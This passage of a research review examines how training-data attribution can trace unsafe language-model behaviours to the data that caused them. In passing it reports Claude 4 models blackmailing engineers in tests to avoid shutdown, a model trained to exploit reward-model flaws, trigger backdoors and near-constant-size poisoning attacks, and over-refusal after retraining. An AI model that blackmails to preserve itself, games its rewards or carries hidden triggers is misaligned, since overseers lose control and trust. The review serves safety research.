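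where $v$ is the direction and $a(x)$ is the activations for a reply $x$. This query takes the place of $f$ in the usual influence formula, with the sign flipped so that a positive score means that training more on an example $z$ should strengthen the trait. The rest of the calculation is unchanged, so it takes just as long.

Two older methods approximate this score. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on $z$ with respect to the activations, and let $J_x$ and $J_z$ describe how the parameters affect the activations for the texts $x$ and $z$. Without the inverse Hessian, the score is $-v^\top J_x J_z^\top g$. Treating $J_x J_z^\top$ as the identity matrix leaves $-v^\top g$, which measures whether training on $z$ would push the activations towards the trait. *Projection difference* estimates this by comparing the activations for the training reply with those for the reply the model would have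 written. *Vector filter* leaves out the model's reply and measures only how strongly the training example shows the trait.

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Standard influence functions | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

The twentyfold speed-up therefore applies only to the vector filter. The first two times also leave out the time needed to estimate the inverse Hessian, so the full difference is larger.

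To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each half normal and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school maths. They then retrained the models without the highest- or lowest-ranked examples. Another model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree. Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced both traits, and Concept Influence did better than standard influence functions on every dataset. With insecure code, training on all the data gave an evil score of about 1, while training on a small, highly ranked subset gave about 10.

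The faster methods did well when the bad data resembled the behaviour, but much worse when it didn't. In one maths example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The bad answer doubles 48 instead of halving it, for a total of 144. Nothing about this looks evil, so the vector filter has little to detect, and it sometimes failed completely on the maths data. Gradient methods did better because they estimate what training on the mistake would do to the model. Attribution is probably most useful to a safety team in cases like this, since a person reading the data for signs of malice would miss the mistake too.

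The vector filter, the fastest method, did best on real data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on a public set of human-written conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. This was a mild test, because even the unfiltered data produced little unsafe behaviour.

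Concept Influence requires a direction to trace, which is a problem when nobody knows what is wrong with the model. Kowal and colleagues tested a way around this on a 33-million-parameter model trained to behave badly whenever it saw a secret trigger. They looked for internal features that had appeared only after this training and used those as the query. The ranking separated the trigger examples from normal ones almost perfectly, even though they had not given the method the trigger. They checked the ranking against known labels but did not test it by retraining, and examples this conspicuous are unusually easy to find in a model this small.

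### Deleting examples or rewriting them

Even when attribution finds the right examples, deleting them may not change the behaviour, as Luo and colleagues found with unanswerable questions. They repeated the experiment with harmful requests on OLMo 2 7B, selecting the examples that seemed to encourage refusal most. The table gives scores on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Higher scores are safer, and the unmodified model scored 84.1.

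| Change before retraining | Highest-ranked examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 82.5 | 80.6 |
| Given double weight | 81.6 | 85.3 |
| Replies rewritten as refusals | 85.9 | 84.4 |
| Replies rewritten to comply | 41.6 | 63.1 |

Deleting examples that supposedly taught refusal did less damage than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight made the model slightly less safe. Retraining therefore did not confirm that the model refused because of these examples. Rewriting them to comply with their prompts had a very large effect, which suggests that those prompts are a good place to intervene. But the advantage over random examples depended on the test. On a set of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into helping, the score fell from 79 to 33 after rewriting the selected examples and to 35 after rewriting random ones.

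Rewriting the selected replies as refusals also made the model too cautious. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether models answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, fell from 52 to 25, compared with 50 when random examples were rewritten instead.

Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared deleting bad training examples with correcting them as treatments for emergent misalignment. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on equal parts bad medical advice and ordinary chats, three times for each version of the data. He chose at random which bad examples to change, because his attempt to locate them had failed a test on new data. When he changed none, 28.5% of the model's coherent replies were misaligned.

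| Share of the bad advice changed | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The difference at 10% could be chance, but the larger differences are unlikely to be. Correcting a quarter of the bad advice also worked better than deleting it on Gemma 4 12B and with bad financial advice. Rewording the examples without correcting them showed no benefit. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples and adding correct answers to new medical questions lowered the rate to 23.1%, so some of the benefit of correction seems to come from good medical advice in general.

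These results show that a deletion test can mislead. Deleting half of the bad advice lowered misalignment by only 2.2 points, which could make that half look nearly harmless, even though deleting all of the bad advice in Rosser and Lee's similar mixture eliminated the misalignment. Correcting bad advice is a better remedy than deleting it, but it isn't a cleaner test of the cause, because it removes a bad lesson and adds a good one at the same time.

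The behaviour may also come from an earlier stage of training. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee studied seven habits, including refusing harmful requests and telling users that their feelings are valid, that OLMo 3 7B showed after fine-tuning on about 25,000 documents. They ranked the documents with EK-FAC, probes, activations and a language model, then retrained without the top 10% or 25%. For six of the habits, this generally reduced the habit no more than removing random documents did. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", but removing the top 10% did not make the model use such phrases any less.

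Refusal was the exception. Removing the top-ranked documents reduced it, and adding such documents to the data of a model trained only on coding problems brought it back. Both changes were in the expected direction, which is good evidence that these documents cause refusal. The other habits appeared to some extent even in the model trained only on coding problems. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned an assistant's personality during midtraining and that fine-tuning brought it out. If so, attribution on the fine-tuning data can't find the source, however accurate the scores are.

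### Tracing components and abilities

Attribution can also trace how part of a model developed. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied *induction heads*, components that help a model continue patterns it has already seen in a text. If "Zorald Pfaff" appeared earlier and "Zorald" appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Pfaff" next. The query is how well the head does this, and the influence formula includes only that head's parameters.

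Researchers retrained four Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, through the stretch of training in which induction heads appear. Removing the most influential text, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads, and duplicating it made them appear sooner. Removing or duplicating random text had almost no effect. The most influential text was highly repetitive, such as XML files and meaningless strings of repeated letters. The models' ability to use earlier context rose and fell with the strength of the heads.

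Retraining confirmed that this text makes induction heads develop faster, but not that the heads depend on it. The models eventually reached similar levels with or without it, and the heads continued to develop even when training ignored 95% of the text. Chen and colleagues also ranked text for OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain them. Induction heads are a general mechanism rather than an unsafe behaviour, so to trace deception this way, researchers would first have to find the components responsible for it.

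Matlin and colleagues' study of social reasoning, mentioned in the section on costs, compared social questions with science and maths questions, and reasoning with factual knowledge. Social and scientific reasoning drew on clearly different parts of OLMo 3 7B's pretraining data, and the difference was sharper for reasoning than for knowledge. They call their unlearning experiments "partial causal validation", which is fair, because unlearning literature in a finished model doesn't show how the model would have turned out if it had been trained without any.

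### Diagnoses made without influence scores

Several of the best-known investigations have relied on methods other than attribution. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its replies. Part of its training data consisted of invented documents describing 52 such flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. The three with access to its weights and training data succeeded, partly by searching the data and examining the model's internal features. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

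Anthropic had planted the cause, so nobody needed to retrain the model to confirm it. Attribution might have shortened the search, though the teams found the invented documents without it. In a large corpus, a keyword search for "chocolate" would return mostly ordinary recipes, and only someone who already suspected the answer would search for "reward model". A gradient method could start from a reply with out-of-place chocolate and might rank the invented documents highly.

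Google DeepMind used retraining to trace two faults in Gemini 3 Flash: blackmailing people in a contrived test and denying that the year was 2026. It trained the base model on the same 10,000 prompts with replies from different models (*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*). Both faults persisted when the replies came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were the replies originally used to train OLMo.

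The researchers then changed only some of the replies. For blackmail, they chose the 540 prompts where either model's reply involved role-play, and for date confusion, the 734 prompts where a reply mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's replies to these prompts with OLMo's removed the corresponding fault, whereas dropping the prompts altogether had almost no effect. Retraining therefore confirmed that the replies were a cause, although nobody knows exactly which feature of them produces the behaviour.

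Google DeepMind argues that attribution is a poor fit for such cases because it usually estimates the effect of removing a little data. If any large enough part of the data produces the behaviour, removing a few examples changes nothing. But the researchers had to guess which categories of prompt to test, and they learned little about date confusion from most of their guesses. They could have used influence scores to look for categories they hadn't thought of, then tested those with the same replacement experiment.

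OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a harmless fault to a reward used in training. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. A "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins. The reward used to train this personality scored replies with creature words higher than replies without them in 76.2% of the datasets checked. The habit also grew in replies without the personality, and a search of later fine-tuning data found many creature words.

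OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but its account doesn't report a controlled experiment that retrained the model with only one of these changes. The reward very plausibly started the habit, but how much reused replies then spread it is less clear. Influence scores for the fine-tuning data could help estimate that spread. They would be less useful for the reinforcement learning stage, where the methods Nautiyal tested mostly found the attempts that changed the model most, regardless of what it learned from them.

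An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Anthropic investigated with a tool, described in its *Natural Language Autoencoders*, that translates a model's activations into ordinary language. The translations suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that this led researchers to suspect faulty training pairs, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. They looked for such pairs and found them.

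That is strong circumstantial evidence, though finding the pairs doesn't by itself show that the model would have behaved normally without them. This looks like a nearly ideal case for attribution, because the fault is specific and the examples responsible teach exactly that behaviour. A gradient method might have found them without anyone first guessing what was wrong.

Developers can also fix a behaviour without tracing it to particular documents. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Anthropic wrote new training stories in which AI characters in similar situations behave well and explain their reasons. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Even if the stories caused the improvement, their success doesn't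 show which data taught the earlier models to blackmail. Attribution could help find that data, which would matter most if the same documents also encouraged unsafe behaviour that the test doesn't cover.

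## How accurate must attribution be to support a safety diagnosis?

The accuracy a developer needs depends on how they plan to use the result. A ranking that is right one time in twenty can show an investigator where to look, but is a poor basis for claiming that a corpus contains nothing harmful. A brief literature search found no published accuracy threshold for safety work, and *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* points out that people who use attribution can't tell how large the error is in a given training run. The worked example below and the limits derived from it are therefore original reasoning, not an accepted standard.

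Four decisions, from least to most demanding, call for different measures of accuracy:

| Decision | Measure that matters | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | Precision at k | Wasted reading, or an experiment on the wrong idea |
| Choosing data to remove | Recall | The behaviour survives |
| Establishing a cause | Size of the group effect | The developer fixes the wrong thing |
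| Declaring a corpus free of harmful data | Upper limit on the number of missed documents | People trust an unsafe model |

Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus of a billion cause a model to give dangerous advice. An attribution method ranks the whole corpus and places 500 of the 1,000 in its top 10,000.

### Suggesting a hypothesis

Precision at 10,000 is only 5% here, but harmful documents make up one in a million of the corpus, so they are 50,000 times as common in the top 10,000 as in the corpus overall. Someone who reads 59 documents picked at random from the top 10,000 has a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful one. They would have to read about 3 million picked at random from the whole corpus to have the same chance.

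This is easily enough to form a hypothesis, provided that the reader can recognise a harmful document. The reader will also see more than 50 irrelevant documents, and people are good at finding themes in any set of documents. One safeguard is to mix in documents that rank highly for an unrelated query and have someone sort them all by theme without knowing which query each came from. A theme that is equally common in both groups isn't a useful lead.

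For small models, Sindlinger and colleagues measured a precision at 10 of 26% for Wikipedia facts. That would be ample for a safety diagnosis, but they searched only about 5 million sentences, and rare causes in a huge corpus are much harder to find. In Paulo and colleagues' equal mix of good and bad advice, EK-FAC ranked a bad example above a good one about 92% of the time. If the scores for good and bad examples are normally distributed with the same spread, the average bad example scores about two standard deviations higher than the average good one.

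With the same gap in the billion-document corpus, only about 11 of the 1,000 harmful documents would reach the top 10,000. The corpus has so many ordinary documents that thousands would score very highly by chance. Precision would be about 0.1%, which is still about 1,000 times the base rate. But someone would have to read about 2,800 documents for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one.

Real rankings could be worse, because extreme scores are more common than a normal distribution implies. Grosse and colleagues found that the highest influence scores usually follow a power law. Some of these scores reflect real influence, but Ruis and colleagues noticed seemingly irrelevant documents in the rankings for their 35-billion-parameter model, a problem they had not seen with their 7-billion-parameter model.

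### Choosing data to remove

Deleting the top 10,000 documents would remove 9,500 harmless ones, but these are only about a thousandth of a percent of the corpus, so the low precision hardly matters. The 50% recall matters much more, because half of the documents that cause the behaviour would remain.

Half of the cause may still produce all of the behaviour. If there are $H$ harmful documents and any $m$ of them are enough to produce the behaviour, fewer than $m$ must remain after the removal. Recall must therefore satisfy

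$$\text{recall} > 1 - \frac{m}{H}.$$

If 50 of the 1,000 documents are enough, recall must be above 95%. If ten are enough, it must be above 99%.

Requirements this strict are realistic for some fine-tuning data. A random 5% of Paulo and colleagues' bad career advice was enough to produce the full effect. When they repeated examples to keep the amount of training constant, the most influential 1%, about 59 examples, produced most of it. The least influential 1% had hardly any effect. However, the fine-tuning data contained only bad advice, and the same few examples might have less effect among millions of ordinary ones.

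The behaviour also doesn't always increase steadily with the amount of bad data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on different mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Misaligned answers became steadily more common, on average across the test questions, as the share of insecure code rose. On some questions, though, they appeared suddenly above a certain share, or became less common as the share rose further. Halving the harmful data could therefore eliminate a behaviour on one question and leave it unchanged on another.

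A developer can raise recall by deleting documents further down the ranking, but eventually this removes useful data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the target text. Only 44% of what it flags is hazardous, and using it means losing over 8% of the training data. In the worked example, a developer using a method with the two-standard-deviation gap would have to remove 25 million documents to catch half of the harmful ones, and about 360 million to catch 95%. The most useful measure is therefore recall at the largest removal the developer can accept.

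Removing a few examples can still be worthwhile. In one of *DATE-LM*'s settings, removing 30 examples chosen by a gradient method improved safety more than removing 30 chosen by the safety classifier WildGuard. But making a model safer is easier than eliminating a behaviour.

Developers also can't assume that recall measured on one behaviour applies to another. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution on number sequences that pass on a preference for an animal, as in the owl experiment. The researchers used attribution to choose which sequences to remove, and repeated the training ten times for each result.

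Training Qwen2.5-3B on only the sequences that EK-FAC ranked lowest made it name dogs less often than it did before this training. The same method worked much less well for elephants. For OLMo 3 7B, the rankings of whole sequences were almost useless except for dogs. Scoring individual tokens was more reliable, but the results still varied, and Weckbecker and colleagues could not explain why. They conclude that developers must validate scores for whole examples separately in each setting.

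The required recall also depends on the remedy. Shilov and colleagues propose a method that tolerates missed documents. During training, text labelled as harmful can change only a small, reserved part of the model, which the developer deletes afterwards. Unlabelled harmful text tends to change the same part, because the model already stores similar material there.

They tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. Ordinary filtering became much less effective when it missed even a little of the Spanish. When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, a model trained with the new method learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about a million tokens. If this works on large models, labels with 80% recall could be enough where deletion would need 99%. So far, they have tested the method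 only on models with up to 254 million parameters.

### Causes concentrated in few documents or spread over many

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of documents needed to implant a behaviour in a model is small and stays nearly constant, however much other text the model trains on. Shilov and colleagues infer that larger models need increasingly accurate filters. If the number of harmful documents grows with the corpus but the number needed to produce the behaviour stays the same, the share that a filter can safely miss shrinks.

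When the cause is concentrated in this way, a method has to pick out individual documents from a billion. For half of the harmful documents to reach the top 10,000, as in the worked example, their average score would have to be about 4.3 standard deviations above the average for the other documents, again assuming normal distributions. This is demanding, but if the search succeeds, the developer can delete the harmful documents it finds.

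Other behaviours have causes spread over much of the corpus. In Ruis and colleagues' study, the top 5% of documents accounted for only about 20% of the positive influence. Such percentages are rough because they leave out negative influence, which may cancel much of the positive.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used retraining to test whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much text about AIs behaving badly, a cause spread across many documents. It compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on about 550 billion tokens with and without text about AI, on questions with one safe and one unsafe choice. A keyword filter removed about 9% of the pretraining documents, including science fiction about evil machines. With the filter, unsafe choices fell from 45% to 31% on one set of questions and from 40% to 22% on another.

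This is good evidence that the text as a whole contributed, but only one model was trained on each version of the data, so chance differences between training runs may account for some of the change. The filter also removed neutral and positive text about AI, so the result doesn't show which part of the text was responsible.

Even very inaccurate scores can be useful for a cause like this if the developer averages them over groups. Suppose that documents about AI have slightly more influence on average than other documents, and that the error in each document's score is typically 100 times as large as this difference. The individual scores are practically useless. But if the developer averages a million scores from each group, the standard error of the difference is only $100\sqrt{2/10^6} = 0.14$ times the difference, so the difference would be clear.

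Averaging works only if the errors are independent. If the method overrates long documents, and texts about AI tend to be long, averaging makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Removing spread-out causes also means discarding a lot of data, and few developers would want to lose 9% of theirs. Tice and colleagues got better results by keeping all the original text and adding documents about AIs behaving well, roughly 1% of the total. This lowered unsafe choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions that the new documents did not cover. A developer who can fix a behaviour this way may not need to identify the documents that caused it.

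### Establishing a cause

A ranking alone can't establish that a set of documents caused a behaviour. That takes a removal test, which compares the effect of removing the whole set with the effect of removing similar text at random. If the model behaves differently only when the chosen documents are removed, the evidence is equally good whether the developer found them through attribution, a keyword search or a guess.

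A weak score is therefore enough if the documents it selects have a detectable effect. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 20% of its replies, and that this rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Suppose also that removing part of the cause lowers the rate proportionally. If removing the selected documents lowers the rate by $d$ points, the developer needs about $8 \times 3^2/d^2$ runs with the documents and as many without them for the difference to be twice its standard error.

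Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on H100 chips to train each of their models, which gives the following costs:

| Share of the cause removed | Expected fall | Runs with and without the documents | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 1 each | 40,000 |
| 10% | 2 points | 18 each | 720,000 |
| 5% | 1 point | 72 each | 2.9 million |

Finding ten times as much of the cause through better attribution reduces the number of runs needed for confirmation by up to a hundredfold. Random-removal controls would require additional runs. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, so a developer who suspects the fine-tuning data can test much weaker leads.

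A removal test can miss a real cause, so a developer who sees no effect can try the reverse and add the documents to clean data. Paulo and colleagues found that training on one selected 5% of the bad advice made about 60% of replies misaligned, while training on another 5% made 20% misaligned. Such experiments show that the documents can produce the behaviour, but not that they were necessary for it in the original model.

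The retrained model should also go through the same later stages of training as the original. When Tice and colleagues added documents about AIs behaving badly, unsafe choices rose from 45% to 51% on the first set of questions. But after post-training, this model made fewer unsafe choices than the one without the extra documents. A developer who tested only the pretrained models would have wrongly concluded that the documents made the finished assistant less safe.

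The test questions matter too. According to *Conditional misalignment*, common remedies such as mixing in good data can leave a model that behaves well in ordinary tests but badly in contexts that resemble the harmful data, such as coding. If the developer doesn't test those contexts, a partial removal can look complete. The developer might then release a model that still has the fault, or stop using a supplier whose data wasn't at fault. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that inaccurate influence scores could lead to such unwarranted blame.

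### Declaring a corpus free of harmful data

To declare a corpus clean, a developer needs to know how many harmful documents a search could have missed. Attribution scores don't provide this number, but a random sample can. If a share $p$ of the corpus is harmful, the probability of finding nothing in $n$ random documents is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If someone checks a random million of the billion documents and finds nothing harmful, the 95% upper confidence bound is still about 3,000 harmful documents in the corpus, three times as many as caused the behaviour in the worked example. If the corpus contained 1,000 harmful documents, a random sample of a million would miss all of them 37% of the time.

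Ruling out smaller numbers takes much larger samples:

| Harmful documents to rule out | Random documents to check without finding any |
|---|---|
| 3,000 or more | 1 million |
| 1,000 or more | 3 million |
| 50 or more | 58 million |
| 10 or more | 260 million |
| Even one | 950 million |

These figures assume that the check recognises every harmful document it examines. If it recognises only half of them, a clean sample of a million still allows for about 6,000 harmful documents. If the harmful documents look innocent, like the number sequences that pass on a model's favourite animal, reading a sample puts no limit on how many there are. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe traits passed from one model to another even after filtering, and suggests that the text may contain no sign of them.

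Reading the top 10,000 documents in an attribution ranking and finding nothing wouldn't improve the limit much either, because the developer would still know little about the other 999,990,000. To use the ranking as evidence of absence, they would have to know its recall, which they could estimate by planting documents. If they plant 59 documents and the method finds them all, its recall for documents of that kind is at least 95% at 95% confidence. But real harmful documents may be harder to find than planted ones, and Weckbecker and colleagues' results for dogs and elephants show that even traits planted in the same way can differ greatly.

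A more basic problem is that attribution starts from an observed behaviour. If a model misbehaves only in response to a trigger that nobody has discovered, developers may have no bad reply to trace. They can search for documents that cause known faults, but a clean corpus would also have to be free of documents that cause unknown ones.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It could include a statement such as "a random sample of 58 million documents contained none of this type, so the corpus probably contains fewer than 50, if our check recognises them all". Attribution alone can't support the claim that the corpus contains no harmful data.

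### Why royalties can tolerate larger errors

Attribution errors in a safety diagnosis don't cancel out, because deleting a harmless document doesn't make up for leaving a harmful one in the corpus. This differs from royalty payments, where a collecting society's survey that misses a song by chance one year may overcount it the next, and a publisher's losses on some works tend to cancel its gains on others.

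An attribution method's average accuracy over many investigations doesn't show whether a particular model is safe. Suppose one method finds all the harmful documents in half of its investigations and none in the rest, while another finds half of them every time. Both have an average recall of 50%, and if royalties were based on their findings, an author would earn the same from either method in the long run. But if there are 1,000 harmful documents and any 50 are enough to cause a behaviour, deleting what the first method finds removes the behaviour in half of the cases, while deleting what the second finds never does, because 500 harmful documents remain.

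A mistake in a safety diagnosis can also do more harm than a mistake in dividing a royalty pool. A royalty mistake moves money from one author to another, and the society can sometimes correct it later. A wrong safety diagnosis can affect everyone who uses the model, and withdrawing the model doesn't undo harm it has already caused.

A developer investigating a known fault can retrain the model and see whether the fault is gone, whereas a collecting society doesn't learn an author's correct payment even after paying the author. A developer who can retrain the model, and test it in the contexts where the fault is likely to appear, can use quite inaccurate scores to decide what to try. Without retraining and testing, even a very good ranking only identifies documents that may have caused the fault.
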